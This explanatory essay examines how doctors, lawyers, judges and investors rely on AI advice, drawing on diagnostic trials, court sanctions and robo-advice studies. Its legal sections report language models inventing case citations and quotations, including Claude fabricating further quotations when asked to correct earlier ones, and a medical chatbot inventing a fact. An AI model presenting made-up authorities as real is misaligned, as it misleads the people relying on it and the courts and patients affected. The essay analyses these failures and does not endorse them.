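Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a trial between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o or ignore them. Half the doctors got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Graders, who didn't know which group each doctor was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%.

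The misled group's 73.3% is an average over all six cases, three with good advice and three with bad. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the misled group scored about 62% on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger. The training didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice, but we can't tell from this trial whether it helped, because every doctor had taken it.

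An older experiment found a much bigger effect. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings on breast images. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The five most experienced had worked for over 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

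Neither study had a group that worked without advice. Both compare right advice with wrong advice, so the gap combines what good suggestions add with what bad ones take away. To know whether doctors would be better off without the tool, we need their accuracy alone:

share of wrong advice at which the tool stops helping = (accuracy with right advice − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

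If the most experienced radiologists would have rated 80% of the mammograms correctly on their own, using the tool would lower their accuracy once more than 6% of its suggestions were wrong. If they would have rated only 70% correctly, that threshold would rise to a third.

Two later sources do report how clinicians performed without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below their unaided level. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking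 cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter pauses over these images than when the readers worked alone.

False alarms did not do the same damage. On 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers saw a possible cancer when they worked alone, but two did with the tool. It had marked three areas on that mammogram, none with a suspicion score above 35%, and readers may have found the low scores reassuring. A radiologist can also check a marked area again and dismiss it, but nothing prompts her to recheck an area the tool didn't mark.

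These errors may not be specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment in which doctors received the same advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels.

### What planted errors can show

Qazi and colleagues made half of the suggestions wrong for one group, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% wrong after the opening set. Experimenters plant this many errors because they would need a huge number of readings to learn how doctors react to a tool's errors if it erred only once in 50 cases. Planted errors can show how easily a wrong suggestion misleads a doctor, but they can't show how often that happens in a hospital, because that also depends on how often the tool is wrong.

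The table shows how Dratsch and colleagues' readers would do if a tool were wrong less often. The last column is hypothetical and assumes that readers follow rare errors as readily as common ones.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion is right | Correct when it is wrong | Overall, 30% of suggestions wrong | Overall, 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 78% |
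| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 80% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 81% |

Readers might well be less watchful with a tool that is nearly always right. But even if its rare errors misled the most experienced readers as often as they misled beginners, the experienced readers would still be about 80% accurate overall. The harm would fall on a few patients and could be serious.

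Planted errors also occur in different cases from real ones. An experimenter can attach a wrong answer to a case that the AI would have got right and the doctor probably would have too. An AI's own errors tend to be on hard cases, which the doctor may get wrong anyway. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave seven models the admission records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases. The models did better on the patients whom the hospital's doctors had diagnosed well on admission, with a correlation of 0.57. So a planted error probably lowers the doctor's accuracy more than a real one does.

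This correlation also matters for the argument about pre-emption, because a doctor gains from combining her own view with an adviser's mainly when their errors are independent, and here they were not. If she and the model agree that a patient has a rare blood disease, she should be less reassured than if they tended to make different mistakes.

### When doctors ignore good advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice. The best-known evidence is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave 50 American doctors an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the track-record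 argument implies that the doctors who had it should have copied its answers.

It isn't clear that the doctors under-relied on the chatbot, though. The researchers had refined the prompt that produced the 92%, while the doctors typed their own questions. Of the 25 doctors with access, 14 had never used the chatbot or used it less than once a month, so they may have received worse advice. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against three diagnoses and up to three next steps, which favours a model that can fill in every box over a doctor with ten minutes per case.

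Training doctors to use language models doesn't seem to close the gap between assisted doctors and the model alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan, completed in May 2025. Doctors who could consult a language model averaged 71.4%, and those who could not averaged 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the assisted doctors. Both groups of doctors had taken the training, so the 29-point difference between them isn't evidence that training works. The doctors without the model also scored far lower than the American doctors in Goh and colleagues' study, which left more room for improvement.

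The trial by Qazi and colleagues did not include doctors working without the chatbot. If its doctors would have scored close to 42.6% alone, even the misled group gained from having the chatbot. That is a guess, because the trial's cases may have been easier. But it is quite possible for wrong advice to harm doctors while the tool as a whole helps them.

Under-reliance is easier to see when researchers record a doctor's opinion before and after the advice. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* did this for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners ended up with a wrong diagnosis although the AI had suggested the right one. They switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one after a correct suggestion in only 8% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that matched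 the AI's suggestion.

Students may use this help better than senior clinicians do. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes or added something it missed. Yu and colleagues likewise found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but made no significant difference to specialists.

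The strongest evidence of benefit comes from screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, so the lighter workload doesn't seem to have led to more missed cancers. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it.

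Like the driver who looked at his worn brake pad, a doctor who looks at a highlighted patch of bowel and sees the growth for herself is hardly deferring. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps more in screening than in diagnosis because doctors can easily check a highlighted spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested that explanation, but it fits these results. If it is right, the best evidence for medical AI mostly concerns advice that doctors can assess, and is less useful for judging whether they should defer when they can't.

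### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Newer tools offer suggestions without the doctor having to ask. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. For each consultation, the researchers chose at random whether the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

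The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their lists included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57% with it and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors weren't allowed to look anything up in the unassisted consultations, so the comparison was with doctors who had less help than usual.

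In this trial, the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of consultations because the cases were hard, not because anyone had planted errors. The assistant also ran unseen during the unassisted consultations, so the researchers could check how often doctors reached the same diagnosis as the assistant without its influence.

| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor's first choice matched it, suggestion hidden | Doctor's first choice matched it, suggestion visible |
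|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

The usual measure of over-reliance would count all 29 matches in the last cell, although doctors made the assistant's mistake 40% of the time without seeing its answer. Only the increase from 40% to 57% might be over-reliance, and with so few cases it could be chance. The same is true of the increase in the adjusted figures, from 38.8% to 55.8%.

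Seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, but fewer doctors needed persuading when it was right. Assuming that suggestions never led doctors to reject a diagnosis they would otherwise have given, roughly half of those who would have disagreed accepted the suggestion when it was right, and a little over a quarter did when it was wrong. So doctors showed some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, though they also accepted a fair number of wrong diagnoses.

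The assistant seemed to help doctors most on the hardest cases, by 44 points, and to make them about 8 points worse on the easiest. A distracting list of possibilities could well do harm when the answer is obvious, but part of the pattern is luck, because the researchers called a case easy when unassisted doctors had done well on it. If those doctors did well on a case by chance, the assistant would look harmful on it.

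### When the AI is switched off

Doctors who rely on AI for months may do their job worse when they don't have it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured this directly. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared the procedures the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

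The study had no comparison centres that never got the AI, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones or had fewer growths to find. Three months is also too short to show whether a lost skill comes back. The fall is big enough to take seriously but is not established.

A clinic could still have reason to use the tool even if its doctors do become worse at unaided diagnosis. In the colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors using AI found adenomas in 14.4 more patients per 100, while in Poland doctors found them in 6 fewer per 100 unaided procedures. If both figures held in one clinic, its patients would benefit overall if it used AI in more than about 30% of procedures, though patients examined without AI would be worse off.

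Skill loss also affects the philosophical case for deference. On Raz's test, a doctor should defer if she does better by following the adviser than by judging for herself. If deferring makes her own judgement worse, she will meet that condition more easily each year, even if the adviser doesn't improve. Liu and colleagues worry more about "never-skilling", in which students who use AI from the start never learn to reason through a case. These students would have a strong reason to defer, but they would be unable to tell when they shouldn't.

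### Patients who ask a chatbot themselves

Patients can also ask a chatbot instead of a doctor. The closest thing to a clinical test so far involved AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that between April and November 2025, 98 patients at a Boston clinic completed a typed conversation with the chatbot before a scheduled appointment. The clinic had screened out emergencies, and a doctor watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop one for safety reasons, but they noted one invented fact and added clarifications in five conversations.

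AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the clinic's eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but ranked it first in only 56%. The list is useful to a doctor, who can narrow it down by examining the patient and ordering tests. A patient who simply accepted the first diagnosis would have disagreed with the clinic in 44% of cases. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because many of the doctors had read its report before the appointment. One clinician thought that seeing lymphoma on the list might have made a patient anxious.

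Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it. According to Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026), Adam Rodman, who led the study, said that patients would not have trusted the chatbot without a real doctor behind it. The patients were trusting a clinic that used a chatbot, much as Wolff's patient trusts a doctor who uses a laboratory. Someone who types her symptoms into a general-purpose assistant has no doctor behind it, and the Boston study doesn't show how far she would follow its advice.

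### The three conditions in the clinic

Limited delegation requires an adviser who is better than the person relying on it, and in some of these tests the AI was better. GPT-4 alone outscored doctors in 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports a peer-reviewed study in which Microsoft's system beat generalist doctors, and WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that it scored 83% on complex cases. Both results come from simulations. The live assistant in Spain, which ran on the older GPT-4o, was not clearly better than unassisted doctors.

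The person also has to recognise when a question falls outside the domain. None of these trials tested that, because every question was medical. Some tools avoid the problem by answering only one question, so a clinic can delegate that question completely and still decide everything else itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the result. In a trial of 900 people, it correctly identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and 90.7% of those who did not.

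Even diagnosis is too broad a domain for deference to a language model. The models that Yu and colleagues tested were good at recognising acquired haemophilia but poor at recognising four of the other eight blood diseases, including Castleman disease. Researchers had published less about those four than about most of the others. A doctor might therefore reasonably trust a model less on diseases with little published research, though she can apply that rule only if she already suspects the disease.

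People need to be able to notice when an adviser is doing badly and stop relying on it, and this was the condition that failed most clearly. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who used it saw the alerts one patient at a time, and few could have worked out its error rate from that.

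## What happens when lawyers and judges rely on AI?

Lawyers can catch some of an AI system's mistakes far more easily than doctors can. A doctor may have to watch a patient for days to learn whether a sepsis alert was false, but a lawyer with a database of court decisions can check in minutes whether a case exists. Even so, lawyers keep filing documents that cite hallucinated cases, meaning cases that a language model made up.

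### Fourteen cases that didn't exist

In June 2025, New York lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court to dismiss a trademark claim against his client, Affable Avenue. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered default judgment against Affable in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, so the company lost without a ruling on whether it had infringed.

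Affable would probably not have lost the case over one bad brief. A lawyer for another defendant noticed the false citations within two days and emailed Feldman a list. When Judge Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself, he defended his conduct with a quotation that does not appear in the case he cited for it, *Mata v. Avianca*. In that 2023 case, a judge fined two lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. While waiting for a hearing, Feldman filed a third document that cited another nonexistent case. Failla found that he had misused AI in all three filings and had acted in bad faith. She gave his persistence as a significant reason for the default.

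Feldman said under oath that he had found cases through Google and then put the first brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, then ran the brief through AI again. He admitted he had never fully checked the citations himself. He said he hadn't had time to go to a law library, where he could have used a standard legal database. He suspected the automated review had introduced the false citations.

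Failla didn't believe that part. She concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had failed to verify them. But she added that he would have broken the rules even if his whole account were true, because he had cited cases without reading them.

Affable had relied on its lawyer, Feldman, as Wolff's patient relies on his doctor, and presumably did not look up his citations. American courts treat a party as bound by what its lawyer does, so the company suffered the consequences of Feldman's reliance on AI as well as of its own reliance on him. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman himself to pay $38,877.59 for the work of the lawyer who had reported him.

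A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake even though he knew that the AI had already made errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the order that Judge Jerry Edwards issued in May 2026. The lawyer had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a brief and given the draft to a law clerk, who found that some of the quotations were fabricated. He asked Claude to correct the errors, then filed the new version, in which Claude had made up more quotations, without reading it.

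The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) adds that the judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of the client's motion.

### Checking AI with AI

By their own accounts, both lawyers left the checking to the same kind of adviser that could have made the mistakes. A second check is most useful when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose a draft contains 14 invented cases and an AI checker misses one in five. If three rounds of checking fail independently, they will together miss 0.8% of the cases on average (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the brief will usually contain no invented cases. If every round misses the same cases, about three will remain however many times the lawyer repeats the check.

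Real AI checkers probably fall between these extremes. Language models learn from much the same text, so when one invents a plausible citation, it may well look plausible to another. A model that rewrites a brief can also add new errors, which are not included in the arithmetic.

The Louisiana clerk's check was more useful because the clerk compared the draft with something other than Claude's opinion of it. But the lawyer used the result only to instruct Claude, and nobody checked the new draft the same way.

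Having a colleague check the work instead of an AI doesn't always catch the errors. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers used ChatGPT to write part of a brief. Other partners reviewed it, as she knew they would, but the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. With several people reading the brief, each could assume that someone else had checked the cases. The other side found one invented case and later identified 14 places where the cited cases did not support the brief's claims. In December 2025, the court fined the firm $50,000 and an individual lawyer $10,000.

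Software can also check AI's legal work. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) recommends comparing AI output with court records and describes free tools for doing so. A program that looks up a citation in a database of decisions has no tendency to accept a case because the name sounds right.

Looking up a case shows only that it exists, and a lawyer has to read it to find out what it is about. Feldman's third filing cited a nonexistent case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.* To defend the citation, he sent the judge a search result for a real case with almost the same name. That case was about credit reporting and never mentioned the New York consumer law he was arguing about.

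### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, keeps the best-known record of these incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had about 1,600 cases from 35 countries by June 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

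Many of these cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 such cases among the American entries in October 2026, and 587 involving lawyers. Some courts issued only a warning rather than a punishment.

We can't infer from the total how often AI misleads people who use it for legal work. The total is the product of at least three unknown quantities, so very different situations can produce the same number, as in these invented examples.

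| Filings written with AI | Share containing an invented case | Share of those that end up in the database | Cases recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1% | 20% | 1,000 |

The first quantity is hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one AI detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The third quantity depends on whether an opponent or judge notices the error, whether the judge writes about it, and whether Charlotin finds the decision.

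Changes in the count are hard to interpret for the same reason. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem showed "no sign of abating". Yet Robert reports that Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

He may be right, but the recent figures could still rise. His total grew by over 700 between June and late November, while the figures from July onwards add up to only 493. Some of the difference comes from June, and some is probably older decisions that he found late.

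An experiment can measure how often AI invents citations, because the researchers know the total number of citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The researchers looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier models. At that rate, a brief with 60 citations would contain about four invented ones on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of having none would be under 2%.

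GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, and a lawyer may use a tool that searches real decisions before answering. Such tools also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools.

Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. That seems fair for invented citations that courts have caught. Arguments that misread a real case are harder to spot, so a database of this kind will miss more of them.

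### What a lawyer may hand over

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who presents a document to a federal court to certify, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Failla relied on *Park v. Kim* (2024), in which an appeals court interpreted that duty as requiring lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they cite and so confirm that they exist and are valid.

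The rule leaves lawyers a great deal of freedom. Failla wrote that she did not oppose using AI for research and writing, so a lawyer may ask a chatbot to suggest cases, draft an argument or shorten a paragraph. But the lawyer may not rely on the chatbot alone to establish that a case exists or what it decided. As in the example of the driver with the worn brake pads, this is the difference between taking advice and deferring. The lawyer may take the chatbot's advice about authorities she has assessed, but she may not defer to it.

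The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives advice on lawyers' ethical duties when they use generative AI. According to Vaquill AI, it holds that the amount of checking required "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". This is looser than the rule in *Park v. Kim*, but the two are compatible because the opinion covers everything a lawyer might do with AI, including work that no court will see. A lawyer who cites six cases to a judge has to read all six, but one who sorts thousands of emails with a well-tested tool might reasonably check a sample.

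Raz's test for authority supports the stricter rule for citations. A lawyer with access to court records can check whether a case exists more reliably than any language model, so she has no reason to defer to one on that. It is less clear whether she should defer on questions such as which of two arguments a judge will find more persuasive, since she can't look up the answer and the model might one day predict it better than she can. Rule 11 doesn't stop her from taking the model's advice on such a question, provided the argument she chooses has a proper basis in law.

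Judges have made the same mistake as lawyers. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to help with a draft. Both said the rulings had gone out before their chambers' usual review. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors. Catching an error matters more when a judge makes it, because the ruling takes effect unless somebody objects, whereas a judge can still catch a false citation in a lawyer's brief.

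### When judges overrule the algorithm

Judges have worked with much simpler software for years and have often ignored it. Many American courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A typical score adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

Kentucky began requiring judges to consider such a score in 2011. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the law made release without cash bail the default, although judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. She calculated that about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without cash bail if judges had followed the recommendations, but only 29%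 were. The law changed how judges set bail at first, but the effect wore off as they returned to their old habits.

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a score called the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation for randomly chosen defendants, and neither for the rest. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, found that the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

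Whether this was under-reliance depends on how good the scores were. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Dane County data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They counted a decision as a mistake if it required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on release, or released someone without cash bail who then behaved badly. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse.

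So the Dane County judge seems to have been right not to defer, but the finding comes from one county, and any such comparison depends on how bad one thinks each mistake is. We can't tell from Stevenson's study whether Kentucky's judges were also right. Releases rose slightly after the law changed, but so did missed court dates and new arrests, and someone who thinks needless detention is very harmful could still prefer the recommendations.

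One likely reason judges resist a score while lawyers accept invented cases is that disagreeing takes lawyers more effort. A judge deciding on bail has to form a view of the defendant anyway, and can disagree with the score in a few seconds. A lawyer with a finished AI draft has to spend hours reading cases before she can disagree with it. The risks also differ, because a judge who releases someone dangerous may see it reported in the news, while a lawyer who files an unchecked brief may not get caught.

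In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how far judges may rely on risk scores at sentencing. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the rating because the company kept its method secret.

The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required judges to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn judges about its weaknesses, including that it describes groups of offenders rather than the particular person.

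*Loomis* comes close to requiring the total-evidence view. The rule is hard to enforce because a judge who simply followed the score could write down other reasons afterwards, and they would look much the same as those of a judge who had actually relied on them.

### Legal advice for people without a lawyer

Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have only a chatbot to ask, and little ability to check its answers.

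For *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people. Participants read answers to legal questions, some written by lawyers and some by a language model, and rated how willing they would be to act on them. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's answers than on the lawyers', and a second experiment repeated this result. When they did know, they were about as willing to follow the model as the lawyers.

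In the third experiment, participants tried to tell the two apart. They did slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Their preference for the model's advice therefore can't come simply from failing to notice any difference. The model wrote shorter answers in more complex language, which may have made it sound more expert. The researchers didn't adjust these differences because they wanted realistic advice, so they can't say how much the style mattered.

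These ratings don't measure over-reliance. Participants rated what they would do, with no dispute of their own at stake, and preferring the model's advice is a mistake only if that advice was worse. But the experiments suggest that people would not treat a chatbot's first answer about the law as advice from a stranger, since participants who were told that an answer came from a machine trusted it no less than a lawyer's.

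In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge describes a document that cited the law accurately but had nothing to do with the case. She believes a chatbot wrote it. The person who filed it needed to know which law applied to the dispute, which is much of what people pay lawyers to tell them, and searching a database for invented citations would not have helped with that. The same judge used to get one or two motions from a person without a lawyer and now may get ten in 20 minutes.

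Some of these people are probably still better off. Law360 notes that chatbots have helped people pursue their claims when they can't find a lawyer. Even a mediocre adviser could help someone who would otherwise have missed the deadline to reply to her landlord. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens, since the database of hallucinations doesn't record people whom a chatbot helped.

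### Which conditions held in court?

Limited delegation requires an adviser who is better than the person being advised, and a language model isn't better than a lawyer at citations, because she can look cases up herself. The Dane County score did worse than the judge it advised. A chatbot may well do better than someone with no legal knowledge and no lawyer, but the evidence about lay people is about how willing they are to follow advice, not how good the advice is.

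Lawyers can easily tell which questions about citations they must answer themselves, because case citations have a standard format and anyone trained in law can find every one in a draft. The lawyers in these cases did not think they could safely leave citations to AI. Edwards wrote that the Louisiana lawyer "affirmatively knew the risks", and lawyers at the Illinois firm had published articles about the danger. People without a lawyer have more trouble telling which questions to keep for themselves, as the irrelevant document in Washington shows.

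People can notice that an AI adviser has failed and still not act on it. Doctors using the sepsis program could not easily see its error rate, but Feldman had a list of his false citations within two days. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case, promised that it wouldn't happen again, and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of his next sentence. Jones and colleagues likewise found that many people kept relying on an adviser after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row.

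These lawyers are easy to find because courts write about them. But a lawyer who catches one invented case in a draft and reads every authority from then on does not appear in Charlotin's database.

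## What happens when people rely on AI for financial decisions?

Investors often write down the limits of their deference to a manager, which Wolff's patient never did with his doctor. They do this in an investment mandate, an agreement that lets the manager invest a client's money within stated limits. These usually cover what the money is for, the level of risk and the assets the manager may buy.

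A schoolteacher might give an investment manager £80,000 to invest for her retirement in twenty years. Under her mandate, he can hold funds of shares and bonds, with no more than 60% in shares, but he can't invest in individual companies or borrow. He doesn't need her approval for each trade, and she can end the arrangement by giving notice. The mandate gives her no reason to follow his advice if he tells her to sell her flat.

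Under an investment mandate, an investor delegates judgement within limits set in advance. Some AI advisers work within such a mandate, but a general-purpose assistant will recommend a portfolio without one.

### From a questionnaire to a mandate

A robo-adviser is an automated service that recommends or manages investments. A new client typically answers questions about her age, her income, when she will need the money and how she would react to a large loss. Software converts her answers into a level of risk and a matching portfolio. If she has signed up for ongoing management, the software also trades to keep her investments close to that portfolio.

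One standard way to choose the portfolio is mean-variance optimisation, which looks for the mix of assets with the highest score on this formula:

score = expected return − (λ ÷ 2) × variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns swing, and λ is a number for how much the client dislikes those swings. If she can choose only between a share fund and a safe account, the best proportion to put in the fund is:

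proportion in shares = extra return expected from shares ÷ (λ × variance of shares)

Suppose shares are expected to beat the safe account by 4 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20%. The variance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the proportion to put in shares is 0.04 ÷ (λ × 0.04), or 1 ÷ λ. A client with a λ of 2 should put half her money in shares, and one with a λ of 4 should put in a quarter. Getting λ wrong by a factor of two does as much damage as getting the forecast wrong by the same factor. But λ is a judgement about what matters to the client, like the biopsy patient's view of a missed cancer, rather than a fact about markets, and a few questions about imaginary losses measure it only roughly.

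European Union law requires firms that give personal investment advice or manage clients' portfolios to find out about each client's knowledge, experience, finances and objectives, including how much the client could afford to lose. The firm may then recommend only what suits that client. These suitability rules bind the firm whether a person or a program produces the advice, so they cover robo-advisers.

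It is less clear whether these rules cover a chatbot. They apply to firms that provide investment services, and define advice as a personal recommendation about particular investments. Explaining what an index fund is does not meet that definition. Telling a 52-year-old user to put 60% of her pension in a named fund comes much closer, but the company behind the chatbot may say that it sells a general-purpose assistant, not investment advice. Whatever a court decides, users can get a portfolio from a chatbot without first telling it anything about themselves.

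### Who gains from robo-advice?

The best-known early evidence on robo-advice comes from India, where a large brokerage firm introduced a portfolio tool for its clients in 2015. CFA Institute (2019) describes the tool as a constrained form of mean-variance optimisation for Indian shares. It used a client's existing holdings to propose new proportions, and the client could make all the trades with one click or ignore the proposal. Clients therefore decided each time whether to follow the advice, and did not sign a standing mandate.

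*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) found that the effect of using a robo-adviser depended on how clients had invested before. Those with poorly diversified portfolios bought more stocks, and their returns became steadier and higher. In an earlier version of the study (2018), clients who had held fewer than five stocks were better diversified and did better after using the tool, but it barely changed diversification for those who had held more than ten.

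Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose every stock has a standard deviation of 40% and any two stocks have a correlation of 0.3. A portfolio split equally between three stocks then has a standard deviation of about 29%, compared with 24% for ten stocks and 23% for thirty. A program that diversifies portfolios can therefore reduce risk a lot for an investor with three stocks, but very little for one who already owns ten.

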